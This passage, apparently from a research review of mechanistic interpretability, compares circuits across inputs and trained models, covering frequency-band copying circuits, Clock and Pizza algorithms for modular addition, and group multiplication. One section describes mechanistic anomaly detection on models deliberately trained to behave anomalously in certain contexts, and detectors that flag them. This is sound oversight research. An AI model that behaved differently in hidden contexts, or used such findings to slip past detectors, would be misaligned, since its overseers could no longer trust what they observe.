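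$$\Delta_{b\to b'}=\text{Acc}(U\cup C^*_b,\,D_{b'})-\text{Acc}(U,\,D_{b'}),$$

where $D_{b'}$ is the test data for $b'$. *Transfer efficiency* is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the band's own data:

$$\text{TE}(b)=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|-1}\sum_{b'\ne b}\Delta_{b\to b'}}{\Delta_{b\to b}}.$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is the set of conditions. If the added edges were useful only for rare words, the efficiency would be close to 0. It was between 81% and 97%, so edges that ACDC found with rare words helped nearly as much with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits look specialised but don't behave that way.

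They seem to have misdescribed the experiment, though. They define $C^*_b$ as the edges that appear in only one condition's circuit. But in all five models, the gains in the table equal the whole accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit, and they report elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. They probably added back *all* of a circuit's edges outside the core. If so, transfer efficiency measures how well whole circuits transfer, which is still what we want to know, but it doesn't isolate the edges that look most specialised.

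Averaging also hides a difference between the circuits. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands got only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Losses in one direction and gains in the other can largely cancel out. For example, suppose the core alone scores 0, and two circuits have these accuracies:

| | Rare words | Common words |
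|---|---|---|
| Circuit from rare words | 80% | 95% |
| Circuit from common words | 65% | 90% |

Circuits average 85% on their own words and 80% on each other's, for an efficiency of 94%. But on rare words, the common-word circuit scores 15 points lower than the rare-word circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, because the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller common-word ones. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require a second algorithm, but the circuits still aren't fully interchangeable in both directions. Comparing circuits of equal size would test the explanation.

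The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions are the best evidence for a single mechanism. In the four larger models, keeping only these edges was enough to close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The rest of the variation looks much like extraction noise. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three extractions from the same band, yet circuits from one dataset were just as accurate on the others.

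### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

These results depend on *edge-level* evaluation, which keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. Many studies use a looser test, *source-level* evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, and a source-level test keeps all of them even if the discovery method selects just one.

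The universal core of the 1.4B model copied correctly about 12% of the time at edge level and about 97% of the time at source level, an increase of 85 percentage points. The increase in the smallest model was 22 points.

A source-level score is therefore weak evidence of whether the selected edges are enough. A source-level test also can't distinguish circuits that select different edges from the same components. Studies that compare edges need to test edges, although a source-level test can still support a claim about which components matter.

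### Could these tests detect a real difference?

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt to indicate which one applies. Under the first rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the second, it must ignore the prompt and look up the answer in a table it memorised during training.

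Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLPs damaged only the lookup, so the rules really did use different parts. On these six, the same procedure gave a very different result:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Circuit accuracy | 99.9% | 57.7% |

Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%. The control shows that the procedure can detect different mechanisms, but this was an easy case. One rule runs through attention and the other through MLPs, so the overlap alone would have revealed the difference. The control doesn't show whether the procedure would detect two mechanisms that share most of their edges, a possibility the frequency results leave open.

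They also ran interchange interventions, replacing the model's internal state at the final token with its state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But these scores come from the layer where swapping worked best, which is the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the other two. By then the state probably contains the answer. Two different mechanisms would pass this test if they wrote their answers in the same format, so passing it is weak evidence about how the model found the answer.

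One real difference between the bands is how late the model settles on an answer. Its best guess, read off after each layer, settles after 61% to 72% of the layers for common words and after 78% to 90% for rare words. The full model shows the same delay as the circuits, so extraction didn't cause it. Nobody has explained the delay yet. The same mechanism could take longer to produce a clear answer for a rare word, but the delay is a reason not to describe the processing as identical.

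A second task, subject–verb agreement, supports the main result. The model chooses between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. Across three matched bands, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and the edges shared by most conditions were again about as accurate as full circuits. Circuits for rare words weren't consistently bigger this time, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models. So the original asymmetry probably isn't a general effect of word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't repeat the interchange interventions on this task.

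### What the negative result leaves open

The copying circuits did have a small accuracy advantage on their own bands, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation. However, zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so only the 160M model gives a useful comparison. The advantage did disappear in that model. Under mean ablation the advantage wasn't statistically significant, but the estimated efficiency fell to 66% in the 1.4B model, so the cause of the advantage is still uncertain.

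Any advantage in transfer efficiency is small, at least on average. The confidence intervals imply that it is below roughly 0.05 in every model. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every position at once. If rare words needed an edge at one position and common words needed it at another, each circuit would keep the edge at both positions, and transfer would look perfect. A separate check found that the bands differed slightly in where they used the shared edges, by a little more than repeated extractions did.

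Finally, one edge can carry many features. If an earlier head sends a later head one signal for rare words and another for common ones, both circuits contain the same edge. The study doesn't test for this, though other researchers have found the clearest differences between inputs in the features that an edge carries.

### The same head with different signals

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, extract a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, traces why each attention head attends where it does. Before the softmax, the attention score between a token with state $x_d$ and an earlier token with state $x_s$ is

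$$x_d^\top\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s).$$

The matrix $\Omega$ comes from the head's weights, and the right-hand side splits it into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, with strengths $\sigma_k$. Each earlier component can affect the score along each direction. ACC++ ranks these contributions, which the paper calls *signals*, and removes them, strongest first, until the head stops attending to the token. Each edge in the circuit pairs a component with a direction, so two prompts can use the same heads and still have different edges.

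Franco and colleagues traced the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, and the wording hardly mattered. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the wording instead. In both models, the circuits grouped too neatly for the differences between them to be random noise.

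The two GPT-2 clusters use many of the same signals but differ at head 9.9, one of the heads that copy the answer. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model described as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. When the answer is the first name, this feature can't identify it, so head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. An earlier paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), compared GPT-2's circuits for the two orders using SAE features and also found "subtle mechanistic distinctions".

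This is good evidence that the model handles the two orders differently at some level, but it may still be running one algorithm. The signals that reach head 9.9 for the two orders have a negative cosine similarity, which we'd expect if the model stored the answer's position as one variable, with "first" and "second" in opposite directions. The order would then be a value that the algorithm computes, much as $a+b$ can be 3 or 9. A change of sign can't explain the whole difference, because the clusters depend on which components and directions each prompt uses. But Franco and colleagues don't test whether the signals from one order work in prompts with the other order, so we can't tell how much of the difference remains after accounting for the variable's value.

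ACC++ also leaves out part of the computation, because it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal. Only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had a description that reliably distinguished their strongest examples from random ones.

Results in several languages show a similar mix of shared and separate parts. In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 for genetic distance. But the comparison covered only four languages, which make six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

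### Two ways into the same loop

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) ask whether this always happens in the same way. They gave Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and always took its most likely next token. In 82% of cases, the output ended in a loop. For each loop, they then wrote a second prompt containing only the repeated phrase, written twice. Both prompts lead to the same output, so the output can't explain any difference inside the model.

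After the natural prompts, the model was confident from the start of the loop, but after the copied phrases it became confident only around the second repetition. Mahaut and Franzon trained a map from each attention head's output to a prediction of the next token, and measured how strongly that prediction favoured continuing the loop. In Pythia-1.4b, heads 4.4 and 9.9 favoured continuing it in both conditions, head 8.12 only after natural prompts, and head 10.2 only after copied phrases. Many other heads weakly favoured continuing the loop after natural prompts, while some disfavoured it after copied phrases.

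The two conditions also differed when the next token was sampled at random from several likely ones. The model kept repeating itself in both, but after a few repetitions it often switched to a different phrase in the natural condition, while it stuck to the original phrase in the copied condition.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this study as an example of genuine specialisation, but its evidence is less direct than theirs. Mahaut and Franzon didn't ablate any heads, so a head that seems to favour the loop may have no effect on it. Their choice of natural prompts that lead into a loop also partly explains the difference in confidence. The shared heads suggest that ordinary copying can take over after two repetitions, when a natural prompt also contains the phrase twice. If the model has a separate way of *entering* a loop, ablating head 8.12 should prevent natural loops and leave copied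 ones alone, and ablating head 10.2 should do the reverse.

### How much of a circuit recurs between inputs

If every prompt has its own circuit, we can ask how much these circuits have in common. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from 1,000 single-input circuits $C_i$. With $S_P$ for the nodes that appear in at least a share $P$ of them, they calculated

$$\text{Reuse@}P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

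the average share of an input's circuit that belongs to this common set. They used EAP-IG and a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP). For $P=50\%$, median reuse was:

| Nodes | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The amount of reuse between circuits doesn't reliably show whether a model treats different inputs to a task in much the same way. Reuse looks high when heads and MLP layers are compared and low when neurons are compared. High reuse can come from the choice of nodes, because Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP layers among its 234 components. A circuit contains the top 10%, or about 23 components, and the Gemma circuits from EAP-IG consisted almost entirely of MLP layers. Any two sets of 23 out of 26 layers share at least 20, so these circuits would look consistent even if the model did something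 different on every input.

Low reuse of neurons is also ambiguous, since different words may need different neurons for the same step. The few neurons that did recur were important. Ablating a task's own set of recurring neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's set. SAE latents don't solve the problem, at least in Gemma-2-2B, where they recurred only slightly more often than neurons.

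The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56). A difference between two inputs' circuits is therefore meaningful only if both circuits come from the same method, and ideally if a second method finds the same difference.

### The same reason

Another approach is to ask whether two outputs happen for the same reason. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. His example is a model that predicts what a camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. The camera shows the diamond if it's still there, but also if a thief has tampered with the camera. We want to know whether the model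 makes the same prediction for the same reason in both cases.

Christiano suggests finding an explanation $\pi$ of why the model predicts a visible diamond on trusted training data, then testing whether $\pi$ still accounts for the prediction on a new input. The test doesn't require a person to understand $\pi$. It compares an input with a reference set, so it doesn't need an overlap score between two circuits.

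The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes a way to make this more exact. We look for a formal explanation of why a model does well on a dataset, expressed through features of its activations. A feature could be as simple as the product of three activations. We then use only these features to predict the model's performance on a new input. If the prediction is correct, the model is doing well for the usual reason; otherwise, we flag the input.

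In the OR network, suppose $h_1$ fires on all the training inputs where the output is 1, and the explanation is that the output is 1 because $h_1$ is 1. On a new input, $h_1$ is 0 but $h_2$ is 1. The output is still 1, but the explanation predicts 0, so we flag the input. If the explanation were "at least one hidden unit fires", we wouldn't flag it. Both explanations fit the training data, so the proposal needs a rule for choosing between them, and that rule must exclude any explanation broad enough to cover every input.

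ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through an example in which searching for the reason behind correlated sensor readings is meant to find gliders, small patterns that travel across the game's grid. The game is much simpler than a language model. ARC's proposal still lacks an agreed definition of an explanation, a practical way to find one in a large network, and a principled cutoff for how well it must predict. Causal scrubbing has a definite procedure, but a person has to supply the hypothesis.

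Existing experiments test a simpler idea. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* trained detectors to flag inputs whose internal features differ substantially from those in a training set. Researchers had deliberately trained the models, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), to behave normally in some contexts and anomalously in others. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not all. In a follow-up, EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, detection on non-arithmetic tasks was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B. How well detection worked depended mostly on how far apart the average internal states were in the two kinds of context.

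That suggests the detectors respond to differences in representation, which may not reflect differences in reason. In the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found the information that separates two frequency bands in just 12 to 32 dimensions of the model's state. A detector trained on common words might therefore flag rare ones even if the model copies both in the same way.

### Telling a new computation from an artefact

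Suppose two kinds of input, $A$ and $B$, give circuits that differ by more than repeated extraction can explain. Three further tests can help to tell whether the model computes something different:

| Test | If the computation is the same | If it is different |
|---|---|---|
| Run each circuit on the other inputs | Both still work | At least one fails |
| Cut the edges found only for $A$ from the full model | $A$ and $B$ suffer equally, or neither does | $A$ suffers more |
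| Swap an intermediate value between $A$ and $B$ | The output changes as one algorithm predicts | The output doesn't follow that algorithm |

Each test can mislead when used alone. A large circuit may transfer well because it contains both mechanisms, so the circuits should be small and of similar size. Researchers should report transfer for every pair of conditions as well as the average. Cutting edges may have no effect if a backup takes over. A swap can fail because the alignment map is wrong. It can also succeed just because it moves the finished answer, so it's best to swap a value well before the output. The positive control should also include mechanisms that share many edges, since researchers are most likely to confuse these.

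The two name orders in GPT-2 would be a good case for the swap. An experimenter could take a prompt whose answer is the first name and, at the final token, replace the signal that determines where head 9.9 attends with the signal from a prompt whose answer is the second name. If both signals are values of one variable, the head should attend to the second name, and the model should give the wrong answer. If the orders use different mechanisms, the second name won't carry the mark that the new signal matches, and the head's attention should spread out instead of moving to that name. Swapping signals between two prompts with the same name order should leave the answer unchanged.

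## When two trained models solve one task

We can swap a signal between two prompts because the same heads process both. Two separately trained models have no heads in common, so we have to compare descriptions of what each one does. Under the *universality hypothesis*, networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, so these descriptions should match.

The best-studied test is modular addition, where a network gets two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. For example, when $n = 12$, 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a 12-hour clock. The task is simple enough that researchers can write down the candidate algorithms exactly, but they still disagree about whether different networks learn the same one.

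### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It places each number on a circle. For a whole-number frequency $k$, let $w=2\pi k/n$, so that $a$ has the embedding $E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$. The network then adds the two angles by multiplying:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
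$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. With one frequency the runner-up scores 0.998 of the maximum, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer.

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's output lowered the test loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

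### The Pizza

The method above, now called the *Clock* algorithm, has to multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. Attention can do this, because it multiplies what it reads by weights that depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a transformer whose attention weights were constant, using $n=59$. Constant attention can only add or average the two embeddings, and their average is

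$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The direction of this midpoint depends on the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. On a clock face with the hours 30° apart, 6 and 7 have a midpoint at 195°, 0.97 of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, only 0.26 of the way out. Both pairs add up to 13, which is 1 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line is nearest. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

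The network also has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because $|z|=\text{ReLU}(z)+\text{ReLU}(-z)$. The approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ then doubles the half-angle, which gives the logit

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference. The factor is 0 when two numbers are opposite on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Extra frequencies help because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their *Pizza* network, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

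### Two measures and what they detect

Zhong and colleagues use two measures to classify networks. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the logit $Q_{abc}$ for answer $c$ responds to small changes in each embedding:

$$s_g=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\Big(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\Big),$$

where $S$ is a sample of inputs and answers and sim is the cosine similarity. A Pizza's logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are equal and the score is 1. For an ideal Clock, the similarity works out to $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages 0 over all pairs.

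*Distance irrelevance* is the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among input pairs with the same difference, averaged over the differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. An ideal Pizza scores 0. An ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so its score is undefined (0/0). A trained Clock's score therefore depends on how the network departs from the ideal.

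Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network scored 0.99 on symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, and their Clock network scored 0.33 and 0.85. A symmetricity of 0.33 is well above an ideal Clock's 0, so the Clock network may be partly a Pizza, and Zhong and colleagues allow for such hybrids.

Explained variance can mislead because a formula for the wrong algorithm can still explain most of the variance. The Clock formula would explain $8/\pi^2$, or about 81%, of the variance in an ideal Pizza's logits. On single circles of the real Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75%, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found is too high for an ideal Pizza, but a researcher who knew only the Clock formula could easily have accepted 80% as a success.

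Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention in different proportions to find out which training choices lead to which algorithm. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock algorithm, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

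But the argument over Clocks and Pizzas concerns only a minority of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for future work.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks and Pizzas are both versions of one algorithm, which they call the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*. The exact theorem breaks a large modulus into factors. Suppose we want a number modulo 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The answer is 10,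 the only number below 91 that meets both conditions.

Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a factor. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful factors, but a neuron can respond to an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers that are close together on its circle. With frequency 12, the numbers closest to 0 are 5 and 54, followed by 10 and 49, so the neuron responds roughly to multiples of 5. Neurons with other frequencies narrow the answer further.

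McCracken and colleagues also calculate how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks $m$ of them at random, then with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every other answer by more than a share $\delta$ of its own logit, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

Six frequencies are enough for $n=59$, a 95% probability and a lead of one tenth. Earlier studies found three to seven frequencies in networks with trained embeddings. McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, as the formula predicts.

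They then studied individual neurons. In MLPs, Pizzas and Clocks alike, the input to most first-layer neurons, before the ReLU, was close to

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ shift the two waves. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually preserved the network's accuracy, although transformers needed terms in $a+b$ after the first layer. For $n=66$, which does have useful factors, all the architectures preferred frequencies that give exact cosets.

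This is good evidence for a common template in which a network uses a few frequencies, builds neurons that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and adds up their outputs. But the template doesn't specify whether a network multiplies or takes absolute values. McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can implement it, just as a search algorithm can store its list of places to visit in different ways. Their claim is therefore compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues, who described the networks in more detail.

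### Were the Clocks really Clocks?

A later paper by an overlapping group goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the networks labelled as Clocks work like Pizzas. If a neuron shifts both waves by the same amount $\phi$, its input becomes

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

The neuron then depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, as in a Pizza. Across many inputs these sums fill a disc, whereas an ideal Clock's attention output would form a circle.

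Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues released. For one of its frequencies, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the inputs to the first-layer neurons, and the points formed a disc. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair $(a,b)$ activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs were concentrated near $a=b$, as we would expect from neurons that shift both waves equally.

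This is strong evidence against a Clock in which attention finishes the multiplication before the MLP. It is weaker evidence against the original account, because Nanda and colleagues found the terms in $a+b$ in the MLP's activations and said that attention and the MLP compute them together.

The paper's stronger conclusions aren't as well supported. Its proof that a Clock can't occur assumes that no neuron's input contains a product. But a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention had inputs with a term in $a+b$, so attention seems to do some multiplying. The paper also concludes that the two kinds of transformer are "very close to each other under all metrics", but its table lists their difference in gradient symmetricity as very strong. The two groups differ on average, but they overlap, so symmetricity can't classify every network.

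Both papers also studied MLPs without attention. When an MLP received the two embeddings separately instead of added together, it had low symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, like a Clock, so the two measures can't show that attention is multiplying. The first layer of this MLP preserves both embeddings, which together form a doughnut-shaped surface called a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this MLP as the same kind of solution as a Pizza because a Pizza's disc is a linear projection of the torus. But the torus contains only the two inputs before the network has added them, so the similarity shows little more than that both networks place numbers on circles.

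*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the 2025 work as unifying all known algorithms for modular addition, but Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, still treat the Pizza as an alternative algorithm and report that their own networks don't use it.

### The verdict at each level

Whether a network with ordinary attention and one with constant attention run the same algorithm depends on what we compare:

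| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicted answers | Same |
| Approximate-coset template | Same |
| Inputs to first-layer neurons | Mostly alike |
| Gradients | Different on average, with overlap |
| Frequencies used | Can differ between any two training runs |

An ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza produce different logits, so a criterion that compares whole functions would also separate them. One such criterion is the tensor similarity that was used to track a modular addition network through training.

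The coarse template is enough to explain why networks need only a few frequencies. Predicting which sums a damaged network gets wrong also requires knowing how much it relies on the Pizza method, because a Pizza that loses some of its circles fails on pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the remaining circles.

An interchange intervention could measure this directly. In the clock-face example, we would run the network on 6 + 7 and replace attention's output at one frequency with its value from 10 + 3. Both sums are 1, so an ideal Clock's output wouldn't change. In an ideal Pizza, that frequency's contribution to the right answer would shrink from 0.97 to 0.26. A result in between would show how far the network relies on each method.

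Two networks can use the same algorithm and still differ in ways that matter in practice. Sager and colleagues trained MLPs to add modulo 31 and changed only the strength of the error signal that each neuron in the first hidden layer learned from. Making these signals equally strong increased the effective number of neurons in use from 154 to 254 out of 256. This number is $(\sum_j a_j)^2/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. By their checks, the networks still used the same Fourier-based algorithm, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. The spread-out circuits coped better with losing neurons, while the concentrated ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

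Two algorithms can also look different only because of how we label the inputs. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1. Multiplying the numbers is the same as adding their exponents modulo 6. *The Discrete-Log Clock* uses this relabelling to analyse a transformer trained on modular multiplication, where earlier work had found no sparse pattern of frequencies. A comparison using the original labels could therefore miss that one network multiplies in much the same way as another adds.

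### The dispute over group multiplication

A *group* is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, such as numbers under modular addition or rearrangements of five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network turns each element into a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiplies the matrices to get $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

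$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. A rule that turns elements into matrices in this way is a *representation*. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the Clock is a special case.

We can write a rearrangement of five objects as a 5 × 5 grid with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if object $j$ moves to place $i$. The score counts the objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, so it is 5 only when $c=ab$. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used a slightly reduced version of this grid, plus a second representation that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%.

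Different training runs used different representations. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish *strong universality*, in which similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits, from *weak universality*, in which they share only general principles. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion about similar networks. According to McCracken and colleagues, the paper found circuits based on cosets where Chughtai and colleagues had described matrix multiplication. One coset contains every rearrangement that sends object 5 to place 2. If $b$ sends object 5 to place 3, and $a$ sends whatever is in place 3 to place 2, then $ab$ belongs to this coset. A network could combine many such facts to identify $ab$ without multiplying whole matrices.

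The two accounts are hard to tell apart because the grid's entries record these same facts. A 1 in row 2 and column 5 means that the rearrangement is in the coset that sends object 5 to place 2. Finding the representation in the embeddings therefore fits both accounts, and so does finding $\rho(ab)$ in the hidden layer, which Chughtai and colleagues present as evidence for matrix multiplication. The logits are a linear function of the hidden layer, so if they follow the formula for every $c$, a linear map can recover $\rho(ab)$ from that layer, however the network computed the logits. To tell the accounts apart, we have to find which combinations of $a$ and $b$ each neuron responds to at the non-linear step. That step also matters most for Clocks and Pizzas.

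Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to reconcile the two accounts using *compact proofs*. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network's weights to guarantee a minimum accuracy, with less computation than testing every input. For rearrangements of five objects, the inputs are 14,400 pairs. The proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so an explanation with a serious gap gives a weak guarantee.

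Proving a guarantee about a network's accuracy is a stricter test of an explanation than measuring explained variance, which doesn't show whether the unexplained part could change the answers. If the same short proof works for two networks, they share the structure it relies on. But more than one explanation could support the same guarantee, so a proof can show that an explanation is sufficient without showing that it is the only one.

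### From small networks to language models

Language models are too complicated for anyone to write down their algorithms this precisely, so researchers usually compare the roles of their parts. Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuits for IOI and several other tasks through training in Pythia models of different sizes. The attention heads that did a particular job could change during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

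A list of roles, like the approximate-coset template, can fit models that use different mechanisms. A researcher could use the list to predict that a later checkpoint still has heads that copy names, but couldn't safely assume that those heads still respond to the same signal or that an edit made for one checkpoint will work on another.

Researchers could test this by fitting a linear map between the two checkpoints' internal states on unrelated text. They would then take the signal that steers attention away from the repeated name in one checkpoint, translate it with the map, and insert it in the other. If the signal came from a prompt with the names in the opposite order, the second checkpoint should change its answer. Because the map was fitted only on unrelated text, it couldn't have learned to solve the task.

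The same test could also help explain the low Congruity scores between GPT-2 and Pythia. If the translated signal had the predicted effect, it would be evidence for a shared algorithm despite the low scores. A failure would be weaker evidence against one, because a linear map might not be able to translate between the model families. Researchers could check this by using the map to transfer simpler information, such as one of the names. If that worked, a failure with the steering signal would be stronger evidence against a shared algorithm.

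Two models can also reach the same answers through different intermediate results. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To find the month five months after October, the model presumably computes 10 + 5 = 15 and converts that to March. A small network trained only on months could add modulo 12 and never represent 15. Replacing Llama's stored sum with the 16 from an ordinary problem like 9 + 7 should change its answer to April.

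### Evidence for a shared algorithm

To show that two models share an algorithm, researchers need a rival algorithm that gives the same answers but differs at some step. Without a rival, the evidence may fit any correct solution. The Pizza can serve as a rival to the Clock, and the coset account as a rival to matrix multiplication. Researchers then have to intervene at the differing step in both models and check that both respond as the proposed algorithm predicts and the rival does not. The alignment maps used for these interventions must fail on randomly initialised copies of the models.

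Damaging the networks provides a second kind of evidence. If both use the Pizza algorithm, removing all but one circle from each should cause errors on the pairs that are opposite on that circle, even if the two networks use different frequencies. Equal accuracy alone would be no reason to expect this pattern.

Hand-built reference networks would make both tests easier to interpret. Researchers could build an exact Clock and an exact Pizza, add noise until their logits are about as irregular as those of trained networks, and run the tests on all of them. A test that can't separate the two reference networks can't show which algorithm a trained network uses. If a test does separate them, and two trained networks both give results close to the Pizza's, that would be good evidence that they share the Pizza algorithm.
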